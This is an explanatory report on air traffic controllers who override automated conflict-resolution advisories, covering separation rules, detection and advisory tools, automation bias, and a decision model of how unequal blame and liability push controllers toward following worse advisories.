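# When an Air Traffic Controller Overrides an Automated Conflict Advisory: Reliance, Judgement and Blame

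## How controllers keep aircraft apart and what their tools tell them

Air traffic control is the ground service that prevents aircraft collisions and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. Controllers watch aircraft on radar displays and give pilots instructions, known as clearances, about height, heading and speed. For decades software has warned controllers when two aircraft were about to come too close. Some newer tools also propose a manoeuvre to keep them apart, which the controller may reject. If a controller judges the proposal wrong and does something else, and the aircraft still come too close, people disagree about who should be held responsible. That disagreement depends partly on how much time the controller had and what the software had shown.

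### One pair of aircraft

In the high-altitude airspace where airliners cruise, two aircraft under radar control must normally stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). These distances are called the separation minima. Aircraft may cross directly above each other if they are at least 1,000 feet apart in height. A loss of separation occurs when a pair meets neither minimum. Two aircraft that pass 4 nautical miles apart at the same height have lost separation, but they may never have been in danger.

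Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet, each at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, and their paths cross. A is 66 miles from the crossing point and B is 62. They are about 90 miles apart, and nothing on the display looks urgent.

To find out whether they will come too close, write **r** for the position of A relative to B and **v** for the velocity of A relative to B. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, the distance between them is smallest at time

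t = −(**r**·**v**) / (**v**·**v**)

and that smallest distance is the length of **r** + **v**t. With east and north as the axes, **r** is (−66, 62) miles and **v** is (8, −8) miles a minute. The closest approach therefore comes in 8 minutes, at a distance of 2.8 miles, when B has just crossed and A is 2 miles short of the crossing point. The pair will drop below 5 miles about 22 seconds before that. This is a conflict, meaning a predicted loss of separation if nobody acts.

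The controller can resolve the conflict in several ways. Either aircraft can climb or descend 1,000 feet, which takes about a minute, provided no third aircraft is using that level. If A turned right by 5 degrees now, it would pass behind B with a separation of 6.8 miles. Slowing A by 30 knots would give 5.7 miles. Waiting makes all of these options harder. With 2 minutes left before the closest approach, A would have to turn about 20 degrees for roughly the same separation. Slowing down would no longer be practical, because A would have to lose some 85 knots at once just to reach the 5-mile minimum. These figures leave out wind and the time the aircraft needs to respond. A controller may still have good reason to wait, because an early instruction rests on a longer prediction and the pair may turn out to need no instruction at all.

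Controllers usually do this arithmetic by estimate rather than on paper. They add a margin for error and check the chosen manoeuvre against every other aircraft in their sector, the block of airspace they control. Their tools take over parts of that work and differ in how far ahead they predict.

### Warnings many minutes ahead

In much of the world, two controllers share an en-route sector. A planning controller arranges the levels and routes aircraft use to enter and leave it, and an executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart.

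The earliest warning goes mainly to the planning controller. Medium-term conflict detection looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, according to *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) described how an early version worked. The software computes each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its performance and the weather, then refines the path as it tracks the aircraft. It puts a buffer around the predicted path and notifies the planner of any pair whose paths conflict. The notice recommends no action, so the planner has nothing to refuse. The planner may change a level or leave the pair alone and look again later.

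The forecast can show a conflict that won't happen or miss one that will. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that the traditional tools are deterministic and ignore uncertainty in the aircraft's movements. Over 20 minutes, a small error in the assumed wind or climb rate can move the predicted closest approach by miles.

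Many systems add a "what-if" probe, which SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes as a way to evaluate a clearance before issuing it. For example, the controller can enter a new level for A and see whether it would produce another conflict. iFACTS, which the British provider NATS introduced at its Swanwick centre in 2011, does this by projecting flights up to 18 minutes ahead. Because a probe checks the controller's own proposal, the controller has no machine proposal to override.

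The tactical controller tool is for the executive controller and covers a shorter period, usually the next 5 to 8 minutes according to SKYbrary. The example pair is now within that range. Most versions combine the aircraft's current track with a short-range prediction of its path, while some assume that it will hold its present track, speed and level. The tool can also mark a "critical missed manoeuvre", a case where separation depends on a planned climb, descent or turn and would fail if the aircraft did not make it.

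A controller who works out a crossing mentally rounds towards the worst case and adds a buffer, so aircraft A gets a larger turn than it needs. A computed closest approach allows a smaller turn, or none, but SKYbrary warns that the tighter crossing leaves less room if a pilot turns late or flies the clearance wrongly. The same page assures controllers that no potential conflicts exist when the tool shows none. It also cautions that versions based on radar data alone are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. A controller who took the assurance without the caution would stop checking these aircraft for conflicts the tool might miss.

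### Advisories

An advisory is a manoeuvre that a ground system proposes to the controller to resolve a conflict. It is the only output discussed here that a controller can override in the full sense, by rejecting the proposal and doing something else, or nothing. Some local versions of the tactical tool already offer simple advisories, and SKYbrary gives a ten-degree right turn as an example.

AWARE, a project in the European Union's air traffic research programme, uses a more elaborate design. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns two predicted paths into a proposed instruction. The detection module compares every pair of aircraft over the next 15 minutes and finds their closest approach. It scales vertical distance by the ratio of the two separation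 minima, so that 500 feet counts the same as 2.5 miles, each being half the required separation. Without this scaling, 500 feet, which is less than a tenth of a mile, would look far more dangerous than 2.5 miles. The module labels a pair a conflict if the aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. It labels a pair a "situation of interest" if they will be less than 10 miles and 1,000 feet apart, because controllers also monitor aircraft that will pass close together but legally.

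For each conflict, the resolution module generates candidate manoeuvres for either aircraft. The detection module then checks whether each candidate removes the conflict without causing a new one. It tests each candidate three times, assuming the aircraft manoeuvres immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. A manoeuvre counts as conflict-free only if it passes all three tests. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the software calculates again. The conflict calculation uses conventional algorithms, and the artificial intelligence is in the surrounding assistant, which gathers the data and presents the result.

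Some features of this design give a competent controller grounds for disagreement. The module resolves one pair of aircraft at a time. If A is in conflict with both B and a third aircraft, the software does not search for a single instruction that resolves both conflicts, though it may find one by chance. A controller who sees both conflicts may reasonably want a different manoeuvre. The whole calculation also depends on the predicted paths. Pérez-Castán and colleagues note that poorer predictions cause more false and missed alerts and so require a shorter look-ahead. They leave firm targets for those error rates to later work.

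The AWARE design has two modes, which follow levels of automation defined by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In advisory mode, the software shows a proposed manoeuvre and its reasons, and the controller decides and acts. In execution mode, the software announces the manoeuvre, initially for 30 seconds, and carries it out if the controller accepts. In both modes, the controller may refuse and keeps formal responsibility, even where the software sends the instruction. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that the operational and regulatory feasibility of the two modes still needs study, and they count the allocation of responsibility among the main difficulties. For example, advisory mode helps, they write, if workload leaves the controller time to assess the proposal, but the controllers who most need help have the least time.

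American researchers tried another arrangement more than a decade earlier. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, put 12 working controllers in a simulator where a proposed solution appeared as soon as the controller began to enter a clearance. The controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly with the advisories and mostly liked them. Their workload did not change, and neither did the time or distance that aircraft flew. The timing of the proposal matters because these controllers had already started on a solution when the software offered one, whereas an AWARE proposal can arrive before the controller has formed a view.

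### The last two minutes

If nobody has dealt with A and B, a conflict alert, usually called a short-term conflict alert, sounds or flashes at the controller's position. Its look-ahead time is 1 to 2 minutes, according to SKYbrary, so for this pair it would come roughly six minutes into the example. The software uses each aircraft's radar position and reported height, and assumes the aircraft will hold its present track. Some versions also use the level the pilot has selected on board or the level the controller has cleared.

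This simplicity makes the alert robust because it needs no flight plan, but it also means the alert cannot account for pilots' intentions. An aircraft climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger it even though the pilot will level off in time. This is a nuisance alert, which is correct by the system's rules but requires no action. A false alert is one that the system should not have raised. Because the conflict alert proposes no solution, the controller must assess it and act if separation is at risk, but may conclude that no action is needed. Taking no action on a conflict alert is therefore different from overriding an advisory, although in both cases the record will show that the software gave a signal and the controller did not take the action it seemed to require.

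The final layer is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which is on board the aircraft, works independently of the ground and alerts the pilots directly. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), it first displays nearby traffic, then warns when a collision may be imminent, and then gives a vertical instruction such as "climb" or "reduce descent". Pilots must follow that instruction even if it contradicts the controller's. The Council cited reports that crews in the 1990s ignored or wrongly executed 30 to 50 per cent of these instructions.

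Controllers and the onboard computer, TCAS, also measure danger differently. The controller uses distance, 5 miles and 1,000 feet, while TCAS uses the predicted time to a collision. Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close a 5-mile gap in 19 seconds, but an aircraft overtaking another at a 30-knot advantage takes ten minutes to close the same gap. Two aircraft can therefore breach the controller's minimum without triggering a TCAS advisory. The National Research Council thought this mismatch invited misunderstanding, and reported simulator work in which pilots disregarded advisories because they judged the gap by distance while the algorithm used time. That evidence concerns pilots, but the same pattern applies to any advisory whose recipient measures the problem differently from the software.

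A TCAS manoeuvre can disrupt the controller's plan. In the early years of TCAS, pilots often changed height by 600 feet where the manual recommended 300, sometimes entering another aircraft's level, and did not always tell the controller. The radar display shows aircraft from above, so a vertical manoeuvre appears only as changing digits beside the aircraft's symbol. TCAS gives its advisories to pilots rather than controllers, so a pilot's response to one does not count as a controller's override.

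### What is in use in late 2026

Conflict detection, conflict alerts and TCAS are in everyday use, but advisories are much rarer. At EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, current aids are "limited to the detection of conflicts", according to EUROCONTROL's undated *ARGOS Factsheet*. The centre's planned system, ARGOS, would show the controller a set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and carry some out on its own under certain conditions, such as light night traffic.

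MUAC's *ARGOS*, a set of presentation slides from 2023, lists the requirements a solution would have to meet. The required distance between aircraft increases with how far ahead the system is predicting, from 5 miles at the present moment to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The 5-degree turn in the example, which leaves 6.8 miles between the aircraft, meets the legal minimum but would not meet this standard. The system should also try to send aircraft directly to their exit point, climb them as soon as possible and bring them down as late as possible. A controller who rejects such a proposal may therefore be disagreeing about efficiency or margins without doubting that it is safe.

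Other work is still at the simulation stage. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a digital controller that performs selected tasks and coordinates with a human controller to divide the rest. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports, from the centre's own account, that these mixed teams handled up to 25 per cent more traffic in simulations than the present maximum for a sector.

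The best-known new system in 2026, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), instead predicts congestion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, launched it on 21 September, starting with three airports around Washington. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by 10 November the agency had announced its extension to all 22 en-route centres. SMART bases its predictions on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FAA specialists study the output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to apply them. The FAA says the system rerouted 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of ten minutes each.

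SMART is used to plan traffic, not to separate aircraft. The one-page description in the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. The "potential conflicts" it is described as identifying can be misunderstood, because they are clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, often before departure. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which builds SMART, told NPR the software is for traffic managers, who may decline its recommendations. Doing so risks delay and congestion, whereas a controller who declines an advisory for A and B has minutes to find another way to keep them apart.

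SMART has still met opposition. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend it until the agency had answered their questions on safety evaluation, training and oversight. Ryan notes that the November announcement did not address their questions on testing and training. The controllers' union said at the launch that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, according to TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

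### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard terms for relying on such tools too much or too little come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. The paper defines use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too heavily, for instance by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, often because of repeated false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the automation.

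Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, the software uses out-of-date data on a third aircraft and proposes that aircraft A descend 1,000 feet to that aircraft's level, and the controller gives the instruction without looking. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the third aircraft climbs faster than predicted, no warning appears, and the controller does not check.

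An override is disuse when the controller rejects a sound advisory out of general distrust. But if the proposed descent would have put A in front of the third aircraft, the controller who refused it did what the job requires. The controller has to choose before anyone can know whether the descent was sound. An investigator can later replay the recorded traffic with the rejected manoeuvre in place, but has to assume how quickly the pilots would have responded.

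### Who answers, and in what way

Official documents use the phrase "remains responsible" to assign the controller a task, but they don't specify what happens to the controller, or to anyone else, when the task goes wrong. Four consequences are possible, and they fall on different people.

Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault. Colleagues, managers, journalists and the public can all make it without a procedure or standard of proof, and they usually first blame the controller who was at the position. Disciplinary action also targets the individual, but it comes from the employer or the licensing authority and can mean retraining, removal from duty, loss of a licence or dismissal.

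Civil liability is the duty to pay compensation for harm. Claimants normally sue the organisation that employs the controller, or the state responsible for it, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. In the United States, where the FAA employs most controllers, the defendant is the federal government. Claimants may also sue the manufacturer of a defective tool. Criminal liability means prosecution by the state, which can end in a fine or prison. Individual controllers and managers can be charged, and some countries also allow charges against companies. Prosecution usually requires a death or an injury, but some countries also punish endangering air traffic when nobody was hurt.

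Most losses of separation injure nobody, so there is little to compensate and prosecutors are seldom interested. After an ordinary one, a controller can realistically expect blame and discipline. The courts become involved when aircraft collide, which is rare.

A controller either follows or overrides an advisory, and separation is either maintained or lost, which gives four possible cases. This report is about the case in which the controller overrides the advisory and separation is lost.

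| Case | Advisory | Separation | What the outcome leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Followed | Kept | Whether the controller checked the advisory or merely accepted it |
| 2 | Followed | Lost | Whether the advisory was wrong, came too late, or was sound but badly carried out |
| 3 | Overridden | Kept | Whether the advisory would have worked as well, or better |
| 4 | Overridden | Lost | Whether the advisory would have kept the aircraft apart, and whether the controller had good reason to reject it |

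## Why overriding an advisory exposes the controller more than following it

When a controller overrides an advisory and a loss of separation follows, investigators have a record of an alternative that the controller saw and rejected. If a replay suggests that the alternative would have worked, they can argue that the controller could have avoided the loss. If the controller followed the advisory, the record shows that the software proposed the manoeuvre, but not what the controller might otherwise have done. The same loss of separation may therefore have worse consequences for the controller after an override than after following the advisory. This difference is the accountability asymmetry. The claim that it exists comes mainly from the controllers' own international federation, and the support for it is weaker than the federation's wording suggests.

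### The federation's position since 1991

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds in its automation policy (WC 10.2.5) that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation that occurs "due to a resolution advisory" from an automated system. The policy goes back to IFATCA's 1991 conference in Trinidad and Tobago, and IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) gives the full text.

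The words "due to" limit the protection. If the controller rejected the advisory, the advisory did not cause the loss, so the clause does not protect the controller. A neighbouring clause protects controllers who relied on inaccurate data that they could not check. A controller who overrode an advisory because the display showed a wrong height could invoke that clause, but not one who misjudged the crossing from accurate data.

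In the 2024 review, IFATCA said these protections were justified because controllers decide in real time and cannot always verify their data. Both reasons apply equally to a controller who rejects an advisory. But IFATCA found the policy's scope clear and proposed only to shorten the wording. The shorter version still covered losses due to an advisory and left out losses after an override.

IFATCA had described the wider problem two decades earlier, to a conference of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. IFATCA's *The Human in Future Air Traffic Control (ATC) Systems* (2003) warned that software that proposes a solution creates "a possible no-win situation for the controller". Controllers are accountable if they follow the suggestion and an incident results, and also if they do something else and lose separation.

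IFATCA asked ICAO to develop guidelines giving operators indemnity, meaning protection against legal and financial consequences, "when following conflict resolution advisories from any automated system". It requested nothing for those who reject an advisory, and did not explain the omission. One possible reason is that it is easy to tell from the record whether a controller followed an advisory, whereas someone would have to judge which overrides were reasonable. But indemnity for everyone who follows an advisory would also cover a controller who accepted a plainly dangerous one without looking at it.

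IFATCA's Professional and Legal Committee raised the missing case in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), where ATCO stands for air traffic controller. In paragraph 2.32, the committee restates the policy that protects the controller when an advisory causes a loss of separation. It then considers a controller who is sure the advice is wrong and disregards it, but the aircraft lose separation anyway. It concludes that "the ATCO will most certainly bear the liability in reality".

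The committee calls this an assumption. It cites no court case, disciplinary decision or incident in which a controller faced worse consequences because of an override, and there are none in the federation's 2003 and 2024 papers either. IFATCA knows its members' work well, but it also exists to protect them, so it has reason to stress their legal exposure. The assumption does fit Contissa's (2011) broader account of liability in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, in which liability falls mainly on the operators responsible for air traffic control and navigation.

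"Liability" is also a loose word here, because after an ordinary loss of separation the controller faces blame and discipline rather than a lawsuit. Overriding an advisory could make blame or discipline more likely.

IFATCA's policy also does not settle who is liable in law, because, as IFATCA acknowledged in 2025, each state and its legal system decide that. The protection in WC 10.2.5 for a controller who follows a bad advisory may therefore exist only in the federation's manual. The same is true of its policy that a controller's responsibility should fall as automation rises. The committee proposed one addition in 2025, that controllers should know their duties and that accountability for decisions should be clearly defined. This would require somebody to answer the question in paragraph 2.32, but it does not supply the answer.

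The gap remains in more recent documents. In its guidance on accident and incident investigation, IFATCA (2026) states that employers should indemnify controllers who incur liability while carrying out prescribed duties, and that the federation will not support gross negligence. An override could count as a prescribed duty if the employer's rules leave the choice to the controller, but it might not if the rules require controllers to follow advisories. The guidance does not discuss either case. In *Professional and Legal Committee (PLC) Chair Report*, Field (2026) lists papers for the 2026 conference on subjects such as substance misuse and control in conflict zones, but none on overriding an advisory.

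### What the penalty does to the decision

If the asymmetry is real, we can calculate its effect on a controller's decision. Let f be the probability of a loss of separation if the controller follows the advisory, and v the probability if the controller overrides it. Let C be the total penalty to the controller for a loss of separation after following the advisory, counting everything from an awkward interview to the end of a career. After an override, the penalty is C + B, where B is the extra penalty for having rejected the advisory.

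The expected personal cost of following is fC, and the expected personal cost of overriding is v(C + B). A controller who wants to keep this cost low overrides only if

v(C + B) < fC

Suppose an advisory has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a loss of separation (f = 0.010), and the controller sees a manoeuvre with a 0.5 per cent chance (v = 0.005). Overriding would halve the risk. If overriding carries no extra penalty, the controller's expected penalty is 0.005C for overriding and 0.010C for following, so the controller overrides.

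Now let the penalty be twice the ordinary cost, B = 2C. A loss after an override then costs 3C in total, so the expected cost of overriding rises to 0.005 × 3C = 0.015C, while that of following is still 0.010C. The controller therefore follows the advisory, knowing that it is the more dangerous choice. Over 1,000 such encounters, controllers who reason this way will lose separation about ten times, compared with about five if they had overridden.

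Dividing both sides of the condition by f(C + B) gives v/f < C/(C + B), which shows how much safer an override has to be. With f fixed at 0.010, the limits are as follows.

| Extra penalty B | Controller overrides only if v is below | Cut in risk the override must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | None |
| Half of C | 0.0067 | One third |
| Equal to C | 0.0050 | One half |
| Twice C | 0.0033 | Two thirds |
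| Nine times C | 0.0010 | Nine tenths |

These values are illustrative, since IFATCA gives no estimate of B, and no controller calculates such products with two minutes left. The calculation shows only that the penalty discourages overriding, and that it has the most effect when the controller is uncertain. A controller who is sure the override will work has v = 0 and overrides regardless of B.

The controller in the example checked the advisory, saw that it was the worse choice and followed it anyway, which is different from automation bias. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because in both cases the record shows that a controller accepted a poor advisory. Better training in spotting bad advice would help with automation bias, but it would not help a controller who had already spotted the bad advice.

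The same condition suggests a different reading of IFATCA's 2003 complaint. If controllers are equally accountable whether they follow or override, then B is zero and the condition becomes v < f, so the controller has every reason to choose the safer manoeuvre. Equal accountability may be unfair or frightening, especially if C is large, but it does not favour either choice.

Indemnifying only controllers who follow the advisory would change that. If the indemnity halved the penalty for a loss after following but left the penalty after an override at C, the expected penalty for following would be 0.010 × 0.5C = 0.005C, the same as for the override that halves the risk. If it removed the whole penalty, any override that carried some risk would be worse for the controller than following. In practice, some penalty would remain. IFATCA remarked in 2025 that blaming the programmers would not change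 a controller's own sense of liability. Still, IFATCA's request on behalf of controllers, if granted alone, would have created the asymmetry that its legal committee regretted 22 years later.

### When the penalty prevents a bad override

So far the controller has been right about the risks. But a controller might believe that v is 0.005 when it is really 0.020, perhaps because they have overlooked a third aircraft or misjudged how slowly a heavy airliner will climb. The advisory's risk is still 0.010, so this override would double the risk.

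Without an extra penalty, the controller compares 0.005C for overriding with 0.010C for following, and overrides. Over 1,000 such encounters, overriding leads to about 20 losses of separation, while following would have led to ten. An extra penalty of B = 2C raises the figure for overriding to 0.015C, so the controller follows the advisory, which prevents about ten losses.

When a penalty stops a controller from making a bad override, it doesn't correct the controller's mistake. This controller still believes the override is safer, as the well-informed controller does. Because they share that belief and face the same penalty, they make the same choice, so the penalty stops the good override too.

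Whether the penalty improves safety overall therefore depends on how often such beliefs are correct. Suppose controllers believe that v = 0.005 in 1,000 encounters and are right in 800 of them. If they always override, they can expect 800 × 0.005 = 4 losses when they are right and 200 × 0.020 = 4 when they are wrong. The total of eight is lower than the ten expected if they always follow the advisory, so the penalty reduces safety. If they are right in only 500 encounters, always overriding leads to 12.5 expected losses, so the penalty improves safety. The two policies lead to the same expected losses when controllers are right two thirds of the time.

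That fraction depends on the numbers chosen. If a mistaken override carried a risk of 0.050 instead, controllers would have to be right about nine times in ten. So to defend the penalty, an employer would need to know how often controllers are wrong when they reject an advisory and how bad their mistakes are. The employer can't learn either from the number of overrides that end in a loss of separation, because that number leaves out overrides that prevented a loss and good overrides that the penalty deterred.

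The calculation leaves out one way the penalty could improve the controller's judgement. A controller who expects to answer for an override may check the third aircraft before issuing the instruction, and so discover that v is 0.020. But checking takes time that a busy controller may not have, and a controller who expects to follow the advisory anyway has less reason to check it.

### A formal model of costly disagreement

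*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses the same incentive in general terms. It models a person who receives an algorithm's recommendation and faces an extra penalty for being wrong after going against it. Its examples are judges and doctors, not controllers, and it reports mathematical results without an experiment.

The person chooses between a safe and a risky action. A judge, for instance, can jail a defendant before trial or release him. Jailing him is a mistake, with loss c₁, if he would have behaved well, and releasing him is a mistake, with loss c₂, if he commits a crime or fails to appear. The judge and the algorithm share some information, but each also has information the other lacks. For example, the judge has seen the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large set of past cases.

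The algorithm's designer and the judge both want to keep the expected loss from these mistakes low. The judge also incurs an additional loss, Δ, after a mistake that went against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons this loss might arise. Institutions may audit or criticise people who deviate, and people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

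Let p be the judge's estimate, after seeing the recommendation, that the defendant will offend or abscond. Without an extra penalty, the judge releases him if p is no higher than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the algorithm recommended jail, the extra penalty Δ lowers that limit to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and Δ = 5, the limit drops from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The judge then keeps a defendant with a 15 per cent risk in jail, but would have released him without the penalty.

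McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less, and generally makes them follow it more. It also never lowers the designer's expected loss from mistakes, and can raise it because people stop acting on what they alone know. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

A simple case from the paper gives a sense of the size of the effect. A person and an algorithm each receive a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The risky action is wrong if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its own number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person working alone is wrong 25 per cent of the time. With the recommendation, and no penalty for rejecting it, the error rate falls to 12.5 per cent. If mistakes made when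 rejecting the recommendation are treated as three times as bad as others (B = 2C), the rate rises to 15.6 per cent. As the penalty grows further, the rate climbs back towards the 25 per cent of a person working alone.

Unlike controllers, the people in McLaughlin and Spiess's model know the true statistical relationship between the available information and the outcome, so they can be unlucky but not systematically overconfident. The model excludes the controller who estimates v at 0.005 when it is 0.020, and it excludes the case in which the penalty helps. Their proof that the penalty cannot improve decisions therefore supports removing it only to the extent that controllers judge their own reliability correctly.

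The extra cost also applies more narrowly in their model, where the judge incurs Δ only when the recommended action would have been right. In the calculation above, the controller incurs B after every override that ends in a loss, even if the advisory would have failed as well. Investigators could narrow B in the same way by applying it only when a replay showed that the advisory would have kept the aircraft apart. If that were true of half the losses after an override, the expected cost of overriding in the first example would fall from 0.015C to 0.010C, the same as for following. The controller would then no longer have a personal reason to prefer the more dangerous manoeuvre, provided the replay could be trusted.

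McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm as well. If people are too reluctant to reject one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should generally issue it less often. It can also return "don't know" when its prediction is least certain, which removes the penalty for rejecting a recommendation where human judgement is most likely to help. In air traffic control, the software could still warn of a conflict but withhold its proposed manoeuvre when, for instance, it could not predict an aircraft's climb well. The controller would lose any information in the proposal, but would have no advisory to override.

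## The case for holding the controller answerable

Even if software withheld its least certain proposals, controllers would reject some of the others, and some of those overrides would end in a loss of separation. The simplest view is that whoever has the authority to decide answers for the decision. Answering for it means explaining it afterwards and accepting the consequences if the explanation is inadequate. A controller who loses separation after an override may therefore deserve no penalty if they have a good explanation.

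The argument starts with the controller's legal duty to keep aircraft apart, including A and B in the example, whose paths cross at 35,000 feet. The controller may also have information that the software lacks. If the pilot of A, flying east, has just asked to stay clear of a storm to the south, a right turn is a poor choice even if it resolves the conflict. The advisory also alerted the controller to the conflict, and the controller was free to accept its proposal but chose not to.

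The case for holding the controller answerable is weaker if the controller had no warning, because the display never showed the advisory, or no choice, because the system turned the aircraft automatically. If the controller had both, it is hard to name anyone better placed to prevent the loss.

Employers let controllers override advisories mainly because controllers sometimes know something the system doesn't, so an employer can fairly ask what a controller knew. A controller who rejected a sound advisory and can't give a reason has used the freedom to override without the knowledge that justifies it.

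Controllers' representatives insist on this authority. IFATCA's policy is that artificial intelligence shall not replace the controller's decision, and that automated tools should leave the controller in "complete control of the control task". A separate paper, IFATCA (2025), describes tools that assist controllers "rather than dictating a course of action". If controllers claim the decision as theirs, they cannot easily assign its consequences to the software.

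### What the ICAO and FAA rules require

Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets out the controller's basic duties. *The Legal Liability of Air Traffic Controllers* (Erotokritou, 2012), a student journal article, summarises these as preventing collisions, keeping traffic moving in an orderly way, giving pilots useful information and helping to alert rescue services.

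ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), usually called PANS-ATM and since amended, sets out the detailed procedures. When a conflict alert appears, the controller must "without delay assess the situation and, if necessary, take action" to preserve or restore separation. The controller must therefore make the assessment, but judges whether action is needed and what it should be.

Other rules in the same chapter leave the controller much less choice. If a warning shows that an aircraft is too low and the controller is steering it by headings, the controller must tell it to climb immediately. If a pilot reports a TCAS advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre directly affects.

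This contrast supports the view that authority and responsibility go together. ICAO removes both the controller's choice and responsibility in the TCAS case, but leaves the controller with both after a conflict alert. However, the chapter's rules on automated warnings contain no procedure for an advisory from a ground system, so applying the conflict alert rule to such an advisory is an analogy.

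ICAO also recommends requiring an incident report after a conflict alert only if the aircraft infringed a separation minimum. A controller who dismisses an alert and keeps the aircraft apart would not normally file a report. The same judgement will come under closer scrutiny if separation is lost, although ICAO wants authorities to record every alert and analyse whether each one was justified.

American controllers work under FAA Order JO 7110.65. *Chapter 2. General Control* makes preventing collisions the primary purpose of the air traffic control system. Controllers must "give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts", and use good judgement in ranking their other tasks. They must warn a pilot if they are aware that the aircraft is, in their judgement, unsafely close to another.

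The 2014 edition of the FAA's order *Air Traffic Control* tells en-route controllers who receive a conflict alert to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". The word "appropriate" leaves them about as much discretion as ICAO's "if necessary". The order's second chapter also tells controllers to prefer automation procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit. An employer might cite that preference against an override, but it doesn't mention proposed manoeuvres, and reading it as an instruction to accept them would be a stretch.

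### What a reasonably competent controller would have done

In most countries, according to Erotokritou, a claimant must prove that the controller was at fault, usually through negligence. Proving negligence means showing that the controller owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused foreseeable harm. Erotokritou lists Britain and the Netherlands among these countries, while France required gross negligence. In Switzerland liability was strict, so a claimant had to prove only that the controller's actions caused the damage, and a good reason for an override would have been no defence.

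In *Aviation Collisions*, Mahoney (2025), a lawyer who handles claims against the US federal government, explains that the government is immune for acts involving "judgment or choice", an exception that protects its policy decisions. An override is a choice, but that does not make it a policy decision. Controllers have no discretion over whether to separate aircraft flying under instrument flight rules, as airliners normally do. If a controller allows two such aircraft to collide, Mahoney writes, the controller has very likely breached the duty to separate them and the government will have to pay.

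The breach Mahoney describes is the failure to separate the aircraft. A controller who followed a bad advisory into a collision would have failed in the same duty as one who overrode a good advisory. The duty therefore gives no reason to hold one more accountable than the other, although the evidence of fault may differ.

The usual test for that fault is what a reasonably competent controller would have done with the same information, traffic and time. The cases that Erotokritou and Mahoney describe concern weather reports, wake turbulence, runways and collisions, not rejected advisories, so the test applies to an override only by analogy.

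Suppose the software proposes a right turn for A, and the controller refuses because of the storm. Three minutes before the closest approach, the controller instead tells A to descend 1,000 feet, which takes about a minute. The two aircraft will not come within 5 miles of each other for another 2 minutes and 38 seconds, which leaves a margin of more than a minute and a half. The pilot reads the instruction back correctly but sets the wrong level, so A does not descend and the aircraft lose separation. Both the refusal and the instruction to descend were reasonable. The controller might still be at fault for not noticing in time that A's displayed height had not changed, but that would be equally true if the software had proposed the descent.

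Suppose another controller refuses the turn out of general distrust, decides to deal with the pair later and forgets. The controller was negligent in leaving the aircraft on crossing paths, because a competent controller would have resolved the conflict. This would be negligent even without an advisory if the display had shown the danger clearly enough.

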